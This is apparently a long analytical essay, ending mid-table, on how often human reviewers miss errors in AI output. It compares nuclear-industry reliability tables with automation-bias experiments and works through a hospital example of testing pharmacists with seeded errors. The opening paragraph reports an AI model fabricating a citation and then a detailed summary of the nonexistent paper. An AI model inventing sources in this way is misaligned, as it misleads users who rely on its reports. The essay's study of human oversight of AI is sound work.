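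Human Reliability's blog post is itself an accidental example, because an early version cited a paper that did not exist. Its author had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older AI model, to summarize research and find papers. The model made up a citation to a 2018 paper on checking in the nuclear industry, complete with journal and page numbers. When the author asked about the study's method and results, the model produced a detailed summary. A reader later searched for the paper, could not find it, and told the author. Unlike the author's questions to the model, the reader's search produced independent evidence, and it is the kind of active check for which THERP gives a miss rate of 0.01.

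### Tests of the handbook methods

The best-known test of THERP and HEART against real error rates is Barry Kirwan's. *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) describes how Kirwan took 30 error scenarios, nearly all with error rates measured in plants or simulators. Thirty experienced analysts estimated the error probabilities without knowing the measured values. Ten used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used JHEDI, a quicker method from the British nuclear industry. On average, 72% of the estimates fell within a factor of 10 of the measured value. Bell and Holroyd report that no method outperformed the others.

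A factor of 10 is a loose standard for a miss rate, as the example of the nurses and the AI-drafted replies showed. A stricter standard would be a factor of 3, the difference between a miss rate of 0.1 and one of 0.3. If the estimates are lognormally distributed around the measured values with no overall bias, and 72% are within a factor of 10, then about 39% would be within a factor of 3.

The analysts also had little idea which of their estimates were accurate. Boring and colleagues report an overlap of only 23% between the analysts' perceived and actual accuracy. The analysts were overconfident about as often as underconfident, so a regulator can learn very little from an analyst's confidence in a particular value.

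Kirwan's scenarios also differed from AI review. Most resembled maintenance work, in which people carry out familiar actions or follow rules. Kirwan left out tasks that require reasoning from general knowledge, and the analysts who used THERP had trouble with the remaining cognitive and diagnostic tasks. Judging whether an AI model's diagnosis makes sense is a task of that kind. The 72% combines all the scenarios and methods, so there is no separate result for THERP's checking values.

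Results from other tests vary. In an experiment by Bernhard Zimolong, 48 people monitored simulated machines and had to stop them in time for maintenance. They failed 2.9% of the time, while THERP gave 1.6% or 2.4%, depending on the adjustment for conditions. THERP slightly underestimated the error rate, by much less than a factor of 10. The comparison uses a single overall error rate because Zimolong found that THERP couldn't distinguish between the 12 versions of the task.

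A shortened version of THERP overestimated how often American reactor operators fail critical tasks in simulator examinations. *A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure* (Gore, Dukelow and colleagues, 1995) found that operators failed 45 of 4,071 such tasks, or 1.1%, while the method's estimates averaged about twice that. The small estimates were about right, and nearly all the excess came from the large ones.

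If the same pattern held for checking, a value as large as 0.1 might be too pessimistic, which would undermine the criticism of the tables. But Gore and colleagues tested how individuals performed their own tasks, and their assessment excludes the chance that another crew member helps correct the error, which is the part of the method that a claim for human review depends on. Operators taking an examination are also likely to be more attentive than a reviewer on an ordinary day.

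In the German study *Evaluation of Human Reliability on the Basis of Operational Experience*, Sträter (2000) analyzed records of 165 events involving human error at working plants and compared the results with 79 items from THERP. He found good agreement overall, with some deviations that matter for risk analysis. Event reports don't record how often people did the same task correctly, so Sträter needed a statistical model to estimate error probabilities from them. The overall agreement is for all 79 items together, so a THERP value for checking could still be poor.

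Large simulator studies with full crews are also hard to use for measuring how often people miss one another's errors. The NRC has reported on a project, involving organizations from ten countries, that compared the predictions of several methods with the performance of crews in a Norwegian simulator. A crew may succeed because its members caught one another's mistakes, but its success doesn't show how many they missed unless someone also counted the mistakes.

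None of these headline results tests THERP's checker row, and HEART has no such row. The tests support using the methods for rough, order-of-magnitude estimates of error rates in skilled, familiar work. They give little support for a miss rate of 0.1 when a person reviews someone else's reasoning.

Choosing which row of a table to use is another source of error. Boring and colleagues describe a European exercise in which several teams used THERP to estimate the probability that staff would fail to detect that part of a valve had not closed. This task is much closer to checking than most of Kirwan's scenarios. The teams sometimes used different THERP tables, and they often chose different items from the same table. In earlier rounds, some of their estimates had been several orders of magnitude apart, and the later estimates still differed considerably. Even so, THERP produced more consistent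 estimates than the other methods in the exercise.

The NRC has since tried to support its methods with better data. In a 2021 draft, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra collect error data from nuclear operations, simulators, other industries and published experiments. They acknowledge that many conventional methods lack a strong basis in data, and that the resulting uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions.

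IDHEAS-DATA sorts its evidence into 27 tables, most of which cover a single influence on performance, such as noise, fatigue, training or task complexity. None is devoted to checking another person's work. The closest are the table on recovery, which covers how people correct earlier failures, and the table on dependence between human actions. An engineer could search them for evidence about a particular kind of review, but would still have to decide whether each case resembles a person reading an AI model's output.

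## Putting the numbers side by side

People in the experiments missed errors roughly two to seven times as often as predicted by the THERP row that best fits the task. Most of their miss rates are more than 100 times HEART's type F value, but that value is for a different kind of task. How much the tables seem to overstate the reliability of human reviewers therefore depends first on which row an engineer uses.

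### The ratios

For commission errors, the comparison is with THERP's checking values. Each ratio below is a measured miss rate divided by a nominal value.

| Experiment | Measured miss rate | Ratio to 0.1 (check with written materials) | Ratio to 0.2 (check without them) | Ratio to 0.003 (HEART type F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight simulator, 80 students | 65% | 6.5 | 3.3 | 217 |
| Flight simulator, 144 students | 54% | 5.4 | 2.7 | 180 |
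| Mammograms, 27 radiologists | 55% to 80% (upper limits) | 5.5 to 8 | 2.8 to 4 | 183 to 267 |
| ChatGPT-4o trial, 44 physicians | 38% | 3.8 | 1.9 | 127 |
| Tumor cells, 28 pathology experts | At least 14% | At least 1.4 | At least 0.7 | At least 47 |

The 0.1 row suits the flight simulator, where the map and gauges gave students something reliable to compare each instruction with. The 0.2 row better suits the radiologists and physicians, who had to rely mostly on their own knowledge. With those pairings, the ratio is 5.4 to 6.5 for the simulator, 2.8 to 4 for the mammograms and 1.9 for the ChatGPT-4o trial. The last column shows only the error that results from misreading type F as a miss rate.

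The ratios are just as large when people make the errors. Nurses checking alone missed 46% of the planted wrong drugs and 91% of the wrong doses, which is 4.6 and 9.1 times THERP's figure of 0.1. A ratio of 4 or 5 therefore doesn't prove that automation caused the misses.

Omission errors should instead be compared with THERP's values for scanning displays that have no alarm. The simulator's gauges had red zones, so the values for meters with limit marks are the closest match.

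| Omission rate in the flight simulator | Ratio to 1st scan (0.05) | Ratio to 2nd scan (0.31) | Ratio to 3rd scan (0.50) | Ratio to 8th scan (0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41% (80 students) | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 31% (144 students) | 6.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The 41% omission rate is also about four times the 0.1 for an ordinary check. This ratio is useful for scale, but the 0.1 is a value for commission errors.

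THERP's scans are an hour apart, and the students flew for about an hour in all, so an analyst going by the clock would choose the first scan and predict that they would miss 5% of events. Students without the aid missed 3%, which is close to that prediction, but students with the aid missed 41%, about eight times as many as predicted. The rates for later scans fit the students with the aid better, perhaps because the aid announced nearly every event and they seldom found one for themselves, much like an operator who has looked at a normal panel several times. THERP contains a number near 41%, but I doubt that many analysts would have picked it in advance.

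### Whether the gap exceeds THERP's own uncertainty

Swain and Guttmann gave an ordinary check a range of 0.02 to 0.5, so a measured rate of 0.4 doesn't contradict them. If the uncertainty is lognormal and those bounds are the 5th and 95th percentiles, a miss rate *r* lies this many standard deviations above the median:

$$z = \frac{\ln(r/0.1)}{\ln 5 / 1.645} = \frac{\ln(r/0.1)}{0.978}$$

For 0.41, *z* is 1.44, which is near the 93rd percentile. For 0.65, it is 1.91, near the 97th.

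| Miss rate | Percentile if the median is 0.1 | Percentile if the median is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 91st | 74th |
| 41% (omission rate, for scale) | 93rd | 77th |
| 55% | 96th | 85th |
| 65% | 97th | 89th |
| 80% | 98th | 92nd |

Individually, these results are high compared with the median of 0.2, but none falls outside the table's 90% range.

The experiments fit the table less well together than they do individually. Three separate research groups measured commission rates of 38% or more, in the flight simulator, the mammogram experiment and the ChatGPT-4o trial. If the bounds describe how miss rates vary between checking tasks, with a median of 0.1, the chance that three randomly chosen tasks would all reach 38% is 0.086³, or about 1 in 1,600. With a median of 0.2, it is about 1 in 60.

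However, researchers who study automation bias choose tasks on which people are likely to err, rather than picking tasks at random, and they make the wrong advice plausible. The bounds may also describe uncertainty about a single typical miss rate that all ordinary checks share. In that case, one inaccurate estimate by Swain and Guttmann would explain all three results, and a true value of 0.5 would be at the edge of the range they allowed.

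A practical problem for safety cases is that engineers tend to carry forward one number without its range. Out of 200 wrong outputs, reviewers would miss 20 at the table's median rate of 0.1, 76 at the rate from the ChatGPT-4o trial, and 130 at the rate from the first simulator experiment. Using the distribution's mean, 0.16, instead of its median narrows the gap only a little, making the simulator experiment's 65% miss rate four times the table value instead of 6.5 times.

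### How much dependence would close the gap

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine THERP's five dependence formulas into one, with a degree of dependence *a* that can take any value from 0 to 100%:

$$\text{miss rate} = a + (1 - a)N \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{\text{miss rate} - N}{1 - N}$$

*N* is the miss rate without dependence. The value of *a* is 5% for low dependence, 14.3% for moderate and 50% for high. Solving the formula for *a* gives the dependence that would reproduce each measured rate.

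| Miss rate | Degree of dependence if N = 0.1 | Degree of dependence if N = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 31% | 23% |
| 41% (omission rate, for scale) | 34% | 26% |
| 55% | 50% | 44% |
| 65% | 61% | 56% |
| 80% | 78% | 75% |

The 41% falls between moderate and high dependence, and the 65% between high and complete. THERP's formulas can therefore produce rates like the ones researchers measured, but the table shows only what level of dependence an analyst would have had to assume to get them.

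If an experiment measured people's error rate without the aid, that rate can replace the handbook's value for *N*. The degree of dependence is then the share of right answers that wrong advice turned into errors. This was 16% for the electrocardiograms, which is very close to moderate dependence, and 39% for the unannounced events in the flight simulator.

Yang and Park found that the values 5%, 14.3% and 50% never had a documented technical basis, and that the handbook recommended revising them once data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades.

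Their own estimates come from student operators who started up a simulated reactor. The degree of dependence was 100% for the two pairs of actions that involved the same part of the display and the same page of the procedure. It ranged from 20% to 53% for the six pairs in which the student moved to a different part of the display. If the pattern holds for review, a person who judges an AI model's answer in the window where the model wrote it will be more dependent than one who has to open another document.

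These estimates are very rough. Each is based on one or two students, out of 12 to 16, who failed at both actions. All eight pairs had at least one double failure, so pairs that showed no dependence may be missing from the list. The same student performed both actions in each pair, which differs from checking someone else's work.

An analyst could choose the dependence level beforehand with SPAR-H's worksheet, which Kelly and Boring include in their course. The analyst records whether the two actions involve the same crew, are close in time, happen in the same location and come with additional cues. If the crew is different, the level is at most moderate, unless the analyst applies the separate rule for long series of checkers. If the crew is the same and the actions are close in time, the level is high or complete.

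SPAR-H doesn't specify whether an AI model counts as part of the reviewer's crew, and the choice greatly affects the result. Starting from a miss rate of 0.1, treating the model as a different crew gives a rate of at most 0.23. Treating it as the same crew gives 0.55 if it works in a "different location" and 1 if it works in the same one, and it isn't obvious what location means for a model. A programmer who works with a coding agent all day could reasonably choose any of these classifications.

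### Shared difficulty

If an AI model and its reviewer find the same cases hard, the reviewer will miss a large share of the model's errors even if neither influences the other. The calculations so far don't account for this, because they treat a high miss rate as a sign that the model influenced the reviewer.

Suppose 90% of cases are easy and 10% are hard. (The figures are invented.) On easy cases, the model is wrong 1% of the time and the reviewer would miss 5% of errors. On hard cases, the model is wrong 20% of the time and the reviewer would miss 60%. Here is what happens in 10,000 cases:

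| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors by the AI model | 90 | 200 | 290 |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 4.5 | 120 | 124.5 |
| Miss rate | 5% | 60% | 43% |

Averaged over all cases, the reviewer's miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60%, or 10.5%. A company that planted errors in randomly chosen cases would measure this rate, which is close to THERP's 0.1. But the reviewer misses 43% of the errors the model actually makes. An engineer who used the 10.5% would expect about 30 uncaught errors and get about 125, even though the example includes no automation bias.

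Software engineers met this problem long ago, when they tried to make systems safer by having separate teams write two versions of the same program. Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain why two versions that each fail once in 1,000 demands will not normally fail together once in a million. When one version fails, we learn that the demand was probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail as well. The chance that both fail is the product of their failure rates plus a covariance, which measures how far the two find the same demands difficult. In the review example:

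$$\underbrace{0.01245}_{\text{uncaught errors}} = \underbrace{0.029}_{\text{AI is wrong}} \times \underbrace{0.105}_{\text{average miss rate}} + \underbrace{0.0094}_{\text{covariance}}$$

The covariance accounts for three quarters of the uncaught errors. The covariance term drops out of the equation only if the miss rate used is the 43% for the model's actual errors.

*Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) models a "primary" program whose output passes to a checker. The same kind of covariance appears as with two separately written programs, even though the checker only has to verify a result. The paper also describes the mistake in the example as a tempting one. An assessor sorts the cases into classes, measures the checker in each class, and averages the results by how common the classes are. The weights should instead reflect how many of the primary's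 errors fall in each class.

In their model, the covariance can have either sign. If an AI model fails mostly on cases that people find easy, such as counting the items in a list, a reviewer will catch more errors than the average suggests. In the next table, the reviewer stays the same and only the AI model changes.

| AI error rate on easy and hard cases | Share of AI errors in hard cases | Reviewer's miss rate for the model's errors |
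|---|---|---|
| 3% and 1% | 4% | 7% |
| 3% and 3% | 10% | 10.5% |
| 1% and 5% | 36% | 25% |
| 1% and 20% | 69% | 43% |
| 0.1% and 20% | 96% | 58% |

The model improves only on easy cases between the fourth and fifth rows, and uncaught errors fall just slightly, from 124.5 to about 120. Popov and Strigini point out that fixing a fault the checker used to catch can even make the whole system worse if the repair introduces one that the checker misses.

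Littlewood and Rushby do identify a case in which engineers may multiply probabilities. If the second channel is so simple that it might be perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it runs, the chance that the system fails is at most the first channel's failure rate times the probability that the second is imperfect. They had in mind the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor, which pairs about 100,000 lines of software with a much simpler hard-wired backup. Nobody could claim that a human reviewer is perfect. An engineer might claim that a few lines of code will always reject a dose above a fixed maximum, but that code would catch only errors of that kind.

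Judging by the unaided error rates, shared difficulty accounts for most of the errors on the electrocardiograms and almost none of the omissions in the flight simulator. In these experiments, the researchers chose which advice would be wrong. A real model's errors will tend to cluster on tasks that are hard for it, so shared difficulty could matter more at work than it did in the laboratory.

Real reviewers can have both problems at once. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009), Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues draw on their study of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. With the software, some clinicians made fewer errors on some cases and more on others, and even clinicians who mistrusted it could make more errors. They argue that calling this complacency is too simple.

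Automation bias may be partly rational. Suppose 1% of patients have cancer, and the software marks 90% of the cancers and 10% of the healthy cases. If the software marks nothing, the chance of cancer drops from 1% to about 0.1%. A busy clinician therefore has good reason to spend less time on unmarked mammograms, even though they include every cancer the software misses. Clinicians also can't recall every patient for more tests. If the software's marks lead them to recall more people, they may start to require stronger evidence before recalling anyone with an unmarked mammogram. A programmer who can send back only a limited number of changes a week is under similar pressure, and a training course on complacency wouldn't remove it.

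### Three positions on the tables

People who accept all of these numbers can still disagree about what they mean for THERP and HEART.

The harshest view is that the tables seriously overstate how well human review works. The best argument for it is that the tables nearly always err in the same direction. The commission rates in the flight simulator, the mammogram experiment and the ChatGPT-4o trial are all well above THERP's nominal values, as are the rates for nurses in simulations. On real wards, a second nurse usually seems to miss more than the half of errors that THERP assumes. If the handbook were merely imprecise, we would expect more results below its values. Shared difficulty is another reason to expect the same elsewhere, because a single value for "a check" doesn't account for which errors the reviewer will face.

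The most dramatic figures behind this view come from the wrong rows of the tables. The factor of 200 arises when an engineer uses HEART's type F for review. Compared with the rows meant for checking, the observed miss rates are 2 to 7 times higher, and THERP's own upper bound already covers most of that difference.

Defenders of the handbook reply that the tables are adequate if the analyst uses the right row and the right level of dependence. The ChatGPT-4o trial is their best example. Physicians judging a diagnosis without an answer key fit the 0.2 row, and moderate dependence raises that to 0.31. The measured rate was 38%, with an interval of about 23% to 54%, so an analyst who had made those two choices beforehand would have come close. The simulator's omission rates also fall within the range of THERP's scanning values. On this view, the tables have shown since 1983 that people are mediocre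 checkers, and engineers who claim 0.001 have overlooked this.

I find this persuasive as a defense of the handbook, but much less so as a defense of using it for prediction. The same choices predict other results badly. Moderate dependence gives 0.23 for wrong instructions in the flight simulator, where students followed 65%, and 0.31 for the mammograms, where radiologists gave a wrong rating in 55% to 80% of cases. High dependence would bring both predictions much closer to the results, but an analyst following SPAR-H's worksheet would choose it only by counting the machine as a member of the same crew. Because the method's answers range from 0.1 to 1, analysts can fit it to almost any result afterwards. To test it fairly, they would have to choose the row and the dependence level before seeing the data, and nobody seems to have done this for AI review.

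A third group would reject both sources. They argue that a miss rate applies only to a particular reviewer and a particular stream of errors, so neither a valve inspection in 1983 nor a flight simulator can supply one for AI-written contracts. Popov and Strigini make the most rigorous version of this argument. In their model, the share of errors that a checker catches cannot be defined without assumptions about the program it checks, and a new mix of errors could in principle move that share anywhere between 0 and 1. There is also some evidence from people. Erik Fosshage, of Sandia National Laboratories and Purdue University, had observers verify a basic assembly task against a simple checklist, and their chance of detecting an error still depended on its type.

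The same argument counts against planted errors. Popov and Strigini contrast two uses of artificial faults. Engineers can test how a computer copes with cosmic rays by exposing it to stronger radiation of the same kind. This produces the same mix of faults more often, so the result should carry over to normal use. Engineers also insert typical bugs to compare software products, but the chance of catching those bugs may be unrelated to the chance of catching real ones. Writing wrong diagnoses for ChatGPT to present is closer to inserting typical bugs.

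Taken literally, this position would leave an engineer with no number. It is also a little too pessimistic. Popov and Strigini think 0 and 1 are unlikely, and studies have found commission rates of 38% to 80% in tasks as different as watching gauges and reading mammograms. More importantly, doubts about transfer don't support a claim of a low miss rate, because if neither the handbooks nor the experiments apply, there is no evidence for a rate of 0.01.

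### From the laboratory to the workplace

Everything above assumes that the experimental rates say something about people at work. Critics have objections in both directions.

Many of the subjects were students, which is a fair complaint about the flight simulator study. Yang and Park used student data because professional operators rarely made errors on the same simplified reactor simulator, so student error rates could be far too high for tasks that professionals find easy. Expertise seems to help less on difficult tasks. Even the most experienced radiologists gave wrong ratings more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. An engineer with expert reviewers has good reason to assume a rate below the flight simulator's 65%, but not ten times lower.

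Mortal stakes are not enough to prevent commission errors, although people may take more care when lives are at risk than they do in a simulator. Stein recounts two incidents from the 2003 invasion of Iraq in which operators of the Patriot missile system fired on friendly aircraft that the system had classified as threats, killing three people. A later analysis named unwarranted trust in the system's classification as a primary factor. We can't calculate a miss rate from these incidents because we don't know how often operators correctly overruled the system. The ward studies, in which nurses treated real patients, are better evidence of how people perform when the stakes are real, although the errors to be caught there were made by people. Stein also describes pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but who did so when it happened in a simulator.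 What people expect to do when the stakes are high is evidently a poor guide to what they will do.

Another objection is that aids in experiments fail unusually often. Skitka's failed on 12 events in 100, and the ChatGPT-4o trial had errors in half the recommendations, while a good AI model might be wrong in 2% of its outputs. If this difference matters, it probably means that reviewers miss a larger share of a good model's errors than the experiments suggest. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined 22 studies in which people worked with an imperfect alarm while doing a second task. The more often the alarm was right, the more often people followed it without looking at the evidence. When the alarm's silence was right 10 percentage points more often, people checked the evidence behind it about 9 points less often.

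Reliance may change most sharply with reliability when an aid is very reliable. In one experiment that Schuler describes, Gérard and Manzey found that blind reliance fell by about 25% when the share of cases in which the aid's silence was right dropped from 98% to 93%. Blind compliance fell by as much only when the accuracy of the aid's alarms dropped from 90% to 70%. A reviewer who works with a model that is right 98% of the time may therefore check less than the students did. The evidence on checking is thin, since only two or three of the 22 studies measured it for each kind of signal. The second task also gave people a reason to look away that a full-time reviewer may not have.

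A more reliable model can still be safer overall, even if reviewers miss a larger share of its errors. If the model's error rate falls from 12% to 2% while the reviewer's miss rate rises from 41% to 60%, the share of outputs with an uncaught error falls from 4.9% to 1.2%. This improvement comes from the model's lower error rate, and a safety case that used the old 41% miss rate would underestimate the remaining share as 0.8%.

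I worry, as others do, that the older experiments understate how often reviewers miss AI errors, because their aids gave bare instructions, whereas a language model can produce arguments for its mistakes. The evidence for this is weak so far. Stein reports a large randomized study in which clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed written cases. Accurate AI assistance raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. Systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points when it also gave explanations, and the difference between those two was not statistically significant. The physicians given flawed advice from ChatGPT-4o had an error rate of 38%, while 65% of the students followed a bare instruction, but the tasks are too different for this comparison to prove much. Newer models may still be more persuasive than the systems in these studies.

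The last difference is time. Most experiments require a decision within seconds or minutes, while a regulator may spend months on one document. Stein thinks slow review has advantages. There is less pressure to guess, several people look at the work, and having to write down reasons forces a reviewer to engage with the evidence. Slow review also has dangers that an experiment of an hour or two can't reproduce. Reviewers get used to a reliable tool over months or years, lose skills they no longer practice, and assume that a colleague has already checked. Stein acknowledges that there is little direct evidence yet from AI-assisted regulatory review.

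Reviewers in ordinary workplaces also face obstacles that researchers usually remove. Human Reliability (2024) summarizes focus groups by Milic and colleagues in which intensive-care nurses explained why independent double checks are hard to carry out. The unit's layout can make a second nurse hard to find, the IT system gets in the way, other work competes for attention, and checks become so routine that people stop thinking about them. Because subjects in an experiment do the task they are given, the measured miss rate leaves out every check that a busy team skips.

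## Choosing and defending a miss rate for human review of AI output

An engineer can estimate a miss rate for a safety case in seven steps: define the error, describe what the reviewer sees, pick a starting value, set the dependence, compare the result with the closest experiment, test the reviewers, and report a range.

In an invented example of these steps, a hospital has an AI model draft the medicine lists that patients take home, and a pharmacist must approve each list. The model drafts 10,000 lists a year and gets 2% of them wrong, so the pharmacists receive 200 wrong lists a year. The table shows how many of these they would approve at four miss rates from the earlier sections. Review divides the number of wrong lists that reach patients by the risk reduction factor, which is 1 divided by the miss rate.

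| Miss rate | Where it comes from | Wrong lists approved, out of 200 | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | HEART type F, misread as a miss rate | 0.6 | 333 |
| 0.1 | THERP, ordinary check with written materials | 20 | 10 |
| 0.41 | Flight simulator, omission errors | 82 | 2.4 |
| 0.65 | Flight simulator, commission errors | 130 | 1.5 |

The Energy Institute advises companies to ask first whether they have a compelling reason to want a number. If the hospital could tolerate all 200 errors, it wouldn't need a miss rate. If it couldn't tolerate even 20, it should probably look for another safeguard before spending months on human review.

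### Define the error to be caught

Suppose the hospital counts a list as wrong if it names a wrong medicine, gives a wrong dose, or leaves out a medicine the patient needs. The unit is the whole list, so a list with two mistakes counts once.

A broad definition like this one gives the hospital more errors to study, but it counts a missing vitamin the same as a missing heart drug. A narrower definition, covering only mistakes that could seriously harm a patient, fits the safety case better. But it might leave only 20 of the 200 errors, and the hospital would need years to learn how often pharmacists miss them. One compromise is to keep the broad count and record the dangerous mistakes separately.

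The pharmacists also need to know the definition. Watson and Sides recommend that checkers understand the failure they are guarding against and its consequences, and that checklists specify what to check and against which source. A pharmacist told only to "check the list" may never search the chart for medicines that the list leaves out.

### State what the reviewer sees and when

The safety case should describe the review that people actually do, which may differ from the written procedure. In one of the Energy Institute's examples, a procedure required operators to take a sample while draining water from a fuel tank. None of them did. They judged by smell, sound and sight instead, and the equipment had no simple way to take a sample.

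Practice can also be better than the procedure. Watson and Sides describe two pairs of operators, each of which departs from the intended check. One pair does the whole check twice, separately and at different times, which makes it more reliable. In the other pair, one person checks while the other watches. To find out which way the pharmacists depart from their procedure, someone has to sit with them and note whether they open the patient's chart before reading the draft, after reading it, or not at all.

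Stein recommends that a qualified reviewer form an initial assessment before seeing the AI output. If a pharmacist needs ten minutes to write a list from the chart, doing this for all 10,000 lists would take about 1,670 hours a year. Stein limits the requirement to findings where a missed error would be serious enough to justify the extra work. The hospital might apply it to 1,000 lists that include insulin or blood thinners, which would take about 170 hours. Those lists would need their own miss rate, because the pharmacists review them differently.

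In the rest of the example, the pharmacists read the draft first and have the chart open in another window.

### Pick a starting value

THERP's miss rate of 0.1 for an ordinary check with written materials applies to a pharmacist who compares each line with the chart. The 0.2 row applies to one who only reads the draft. HEART's types C and D give similar numbers before adjustment. THERP's advantage is that it has a row for checking, so the engineer doesn't have to argue that review resembles some other job. HEART's long list of local conditions, such as time shortage and poor feedback, is more useful for deciding what to improve.

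Process plants use a similar limit for operators responding to alarms. *LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011), a consultancy paper on a simplified risk assessment method for chemical plants, estimates that an operator fails to respond properly to an alarm about 5% of the time under ideal conditions. It adds that analysts would normally round this up to 10%. The Energy Institute quotes guidance on IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants. Under that guidance, a company can claim a risk reduction factor of up to 10 for an operator's response without complying with the standard. To claim more, the company must design the whole system to the standard, including the sensor, the alarm and the human response.

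An alarm alerts the operator that something is wrong, but the pharmacist gets no such signal. A claim that review reduces risk by more than a factor of 10 should therefore need stronger evidence than the same claim about an alarm. The example starts with a miss rate of 0.1, or 20 uncaught errors.

### Set the dependence

The 0.1 miss rate already allows for ordinary trust in a colleague, so the engineer needs a further reason to raise it. Here, the engineer can raise it because the pharmacist reads the model's answer before looking at the chart.

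| Level of dependence | Miss rate | Uncaught errors, out of 200 | Argument for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.145 | 29 | The pharmacist has the chart, which the model did not write |
| Moderate | 0.229 | 46 | The draft tells the pharmacist what to expect in the chart |
| High | 0.55 | 110 | The pharmacist reads only the model's summary of the chart |

Bridges and Clark are much stricter. They give no credit to anyone in a workgroup for catching another member's mistake if that mistake starts an accident. Supervisors count as part of the group because trust builds quickly, and maintenance and operations staff usually trust each other too much to count as separate groups. Bridges and Clark normally make an exception if distance or enough time separates the second action from the first. For a check to be independent, Watson and Sides also require the checker to use different sources of information.

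The workgroup rule, taken literally, would give no credit for review by a pharmacist who works with the model every day. That seems too harsh, since even the students in the flight simulator resisted about a third of the wrong instructions. But Bridges and Clark also require that the people who catch errors have an incentive to find and report them, and the hospital should check whether its pharmacists have one. If managers reward them for the number of lists they clear, moderate dependence is hard to defend.

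The example uses moderate dependence, which gives a miss rate of 0.229.

### Compare with the closest experiment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. It is therefore sensible to choose an experiment that matches the review in question on these features.

For the pharmacists, no experiment matches on all of them:

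- The ChatGPT-4o trial, with an estimated miss rate of 38%, had clinicians and a language model. But diagnosis requires more judgment than comparing a list with a chart.
- The flight simulator gave students reliable gauges to check against, much as the chart does for the pharmacists. Its 41% for unannounced events is the closest figure for a missing medicine. But the students weren't professionals, and they had a second task to do.
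- The nurses who checked alone missed 91% of planted wrong doses with no AI involved. This is the closest match if the pharmacists have to recalculate doses.

All of these rates are well above 0.229. The engineer can raise the estimate to about 0.4 or explain why these pharmacists should do better, for example because the interface shows the chart entry beside each line of the draft. Without local data, 0.4 is easier to defend because it is based on counts of what people actually did. At that rate, the pharmacists would approve 80 of the 200 wrong lists.

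### Measure locally

Local evidence can show that an estimate is too high as well as too low. An illustrative HEART analysis from the Energy Institute, for a site where staff load fuel into railcars, gave a probability of 0.01 that a driver would move the railcars with a loading arm still in place. The site loaded trains about three days a week, or roughly 780 days in five years. At that rate, even one movement per loading day would have produced about eight incidents over the five years, but there had been two.

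The hospital can't test its estimate this way, because a wrong medicine list can go unnoticed for years, while a railcar that pulls away from a loading arm is hard to overlook. Few complaints may only mean that nobody traced the harm to the list.

Seeded errors solve this problem because the hospital knows where they are. To run a test, staff copy a past patient's record, put one mistake in the draft, and send it to a pharmacist in the normal queue. They record whether the pharmacist approves it and make sure no approved seed can reach a real patient. Stein recommends periodic blind tests of this kind. Bridges and Clark suggest something similar for alarms, with each operator drilling about once a year. At that pace, a hospital with ten pharmacists would need about three years to run 30 tests, so it should test each of them more often.

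#### How many tests a claim needs

If the true miss rate were 10%, a reviewer would catch 29 seeded errors in a row with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. Zero misses in 29 tests therefore support a miss rate below 10% with 95% confidence. Lower rates need many more tests:

| Claimed upper limit on the miss rate | Tests needed, with zero misses |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
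| 0.3% | 998 |

To support a claim that reviewers miss fewer than 0.3% of errors, the hospital would have to plant about five times as many errors as the model makes in a year.

Good reviewers can also fail the test. If their true miss rate is 5%, they have only a 23% chance of catching all 29 errors. The hospital can allow for some misses by planning a larger test, since one miss in 46 errors, or two in 61, also supports a rate below 10%. It has to choose the size beforehand, because anyone who keeps testing until the numbers look good will eventually pass by luck.

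#### Combining the test with the starting value

If the pharmacists miss 12 of 30 seeded errors, the raw miss rate is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 23% to 59%. A true rate of 10% would produce 12 or more misses in about one in 65,000 tests.

The engineer can combine the result with the handbook value by using a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. Its two numbers act like counts of past misses and past catches. Beta(1,5) is a rough match for THERP's ordinary check. Its mean is 0.17, compared with about 0.16 for THERP, and its 95th percentile is 0.45, compared with THERP's upper bound of 0.5. To update it, the engineer adds the 12 misses to the first number and the 18 catches to the second:

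$$\text{Beta}(1+12,\; 5+18) = \text{Beta}(13,\,23), \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{13}{13+23} \approx 0.36$$

The 95% interval is about 0.21 to 0.52. The engineer doesn't adjust this result for dependence, because the pharmacists could see the draft during the test and their miss rate already reflects its influence.

The starting value now has little effect on the estimate because it has the weight of only six observations, compared with 30 from the test. A starting distribution with the same weight but a mean of 0.4, based on the experiments, would give 0.40 instead of 0.36. But a starting value given too much weight can still dominate the data. If the engineer began with a miss rate of 0.003 and gave it the weight of 1,000 observations, the same 12 misses would raise it only to 0.015. A regulator should therefore ask how many observations the engineer treated the starting value as equivalent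 to.

#### Testing correct outputs too

A pharmacist who rejected every list would have a miss rate of zero. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on tests of how well people work with AI, concludes that testers must measure the catching of AI errors together with leaving correct output alone. The hospital should therefore also record how often pharmacists reject correct lists. If they reject 5% of them, the year looks like this:

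| | Pharmacist approves | Pharmacist rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct list (9,800) | 9,310 | 490 |
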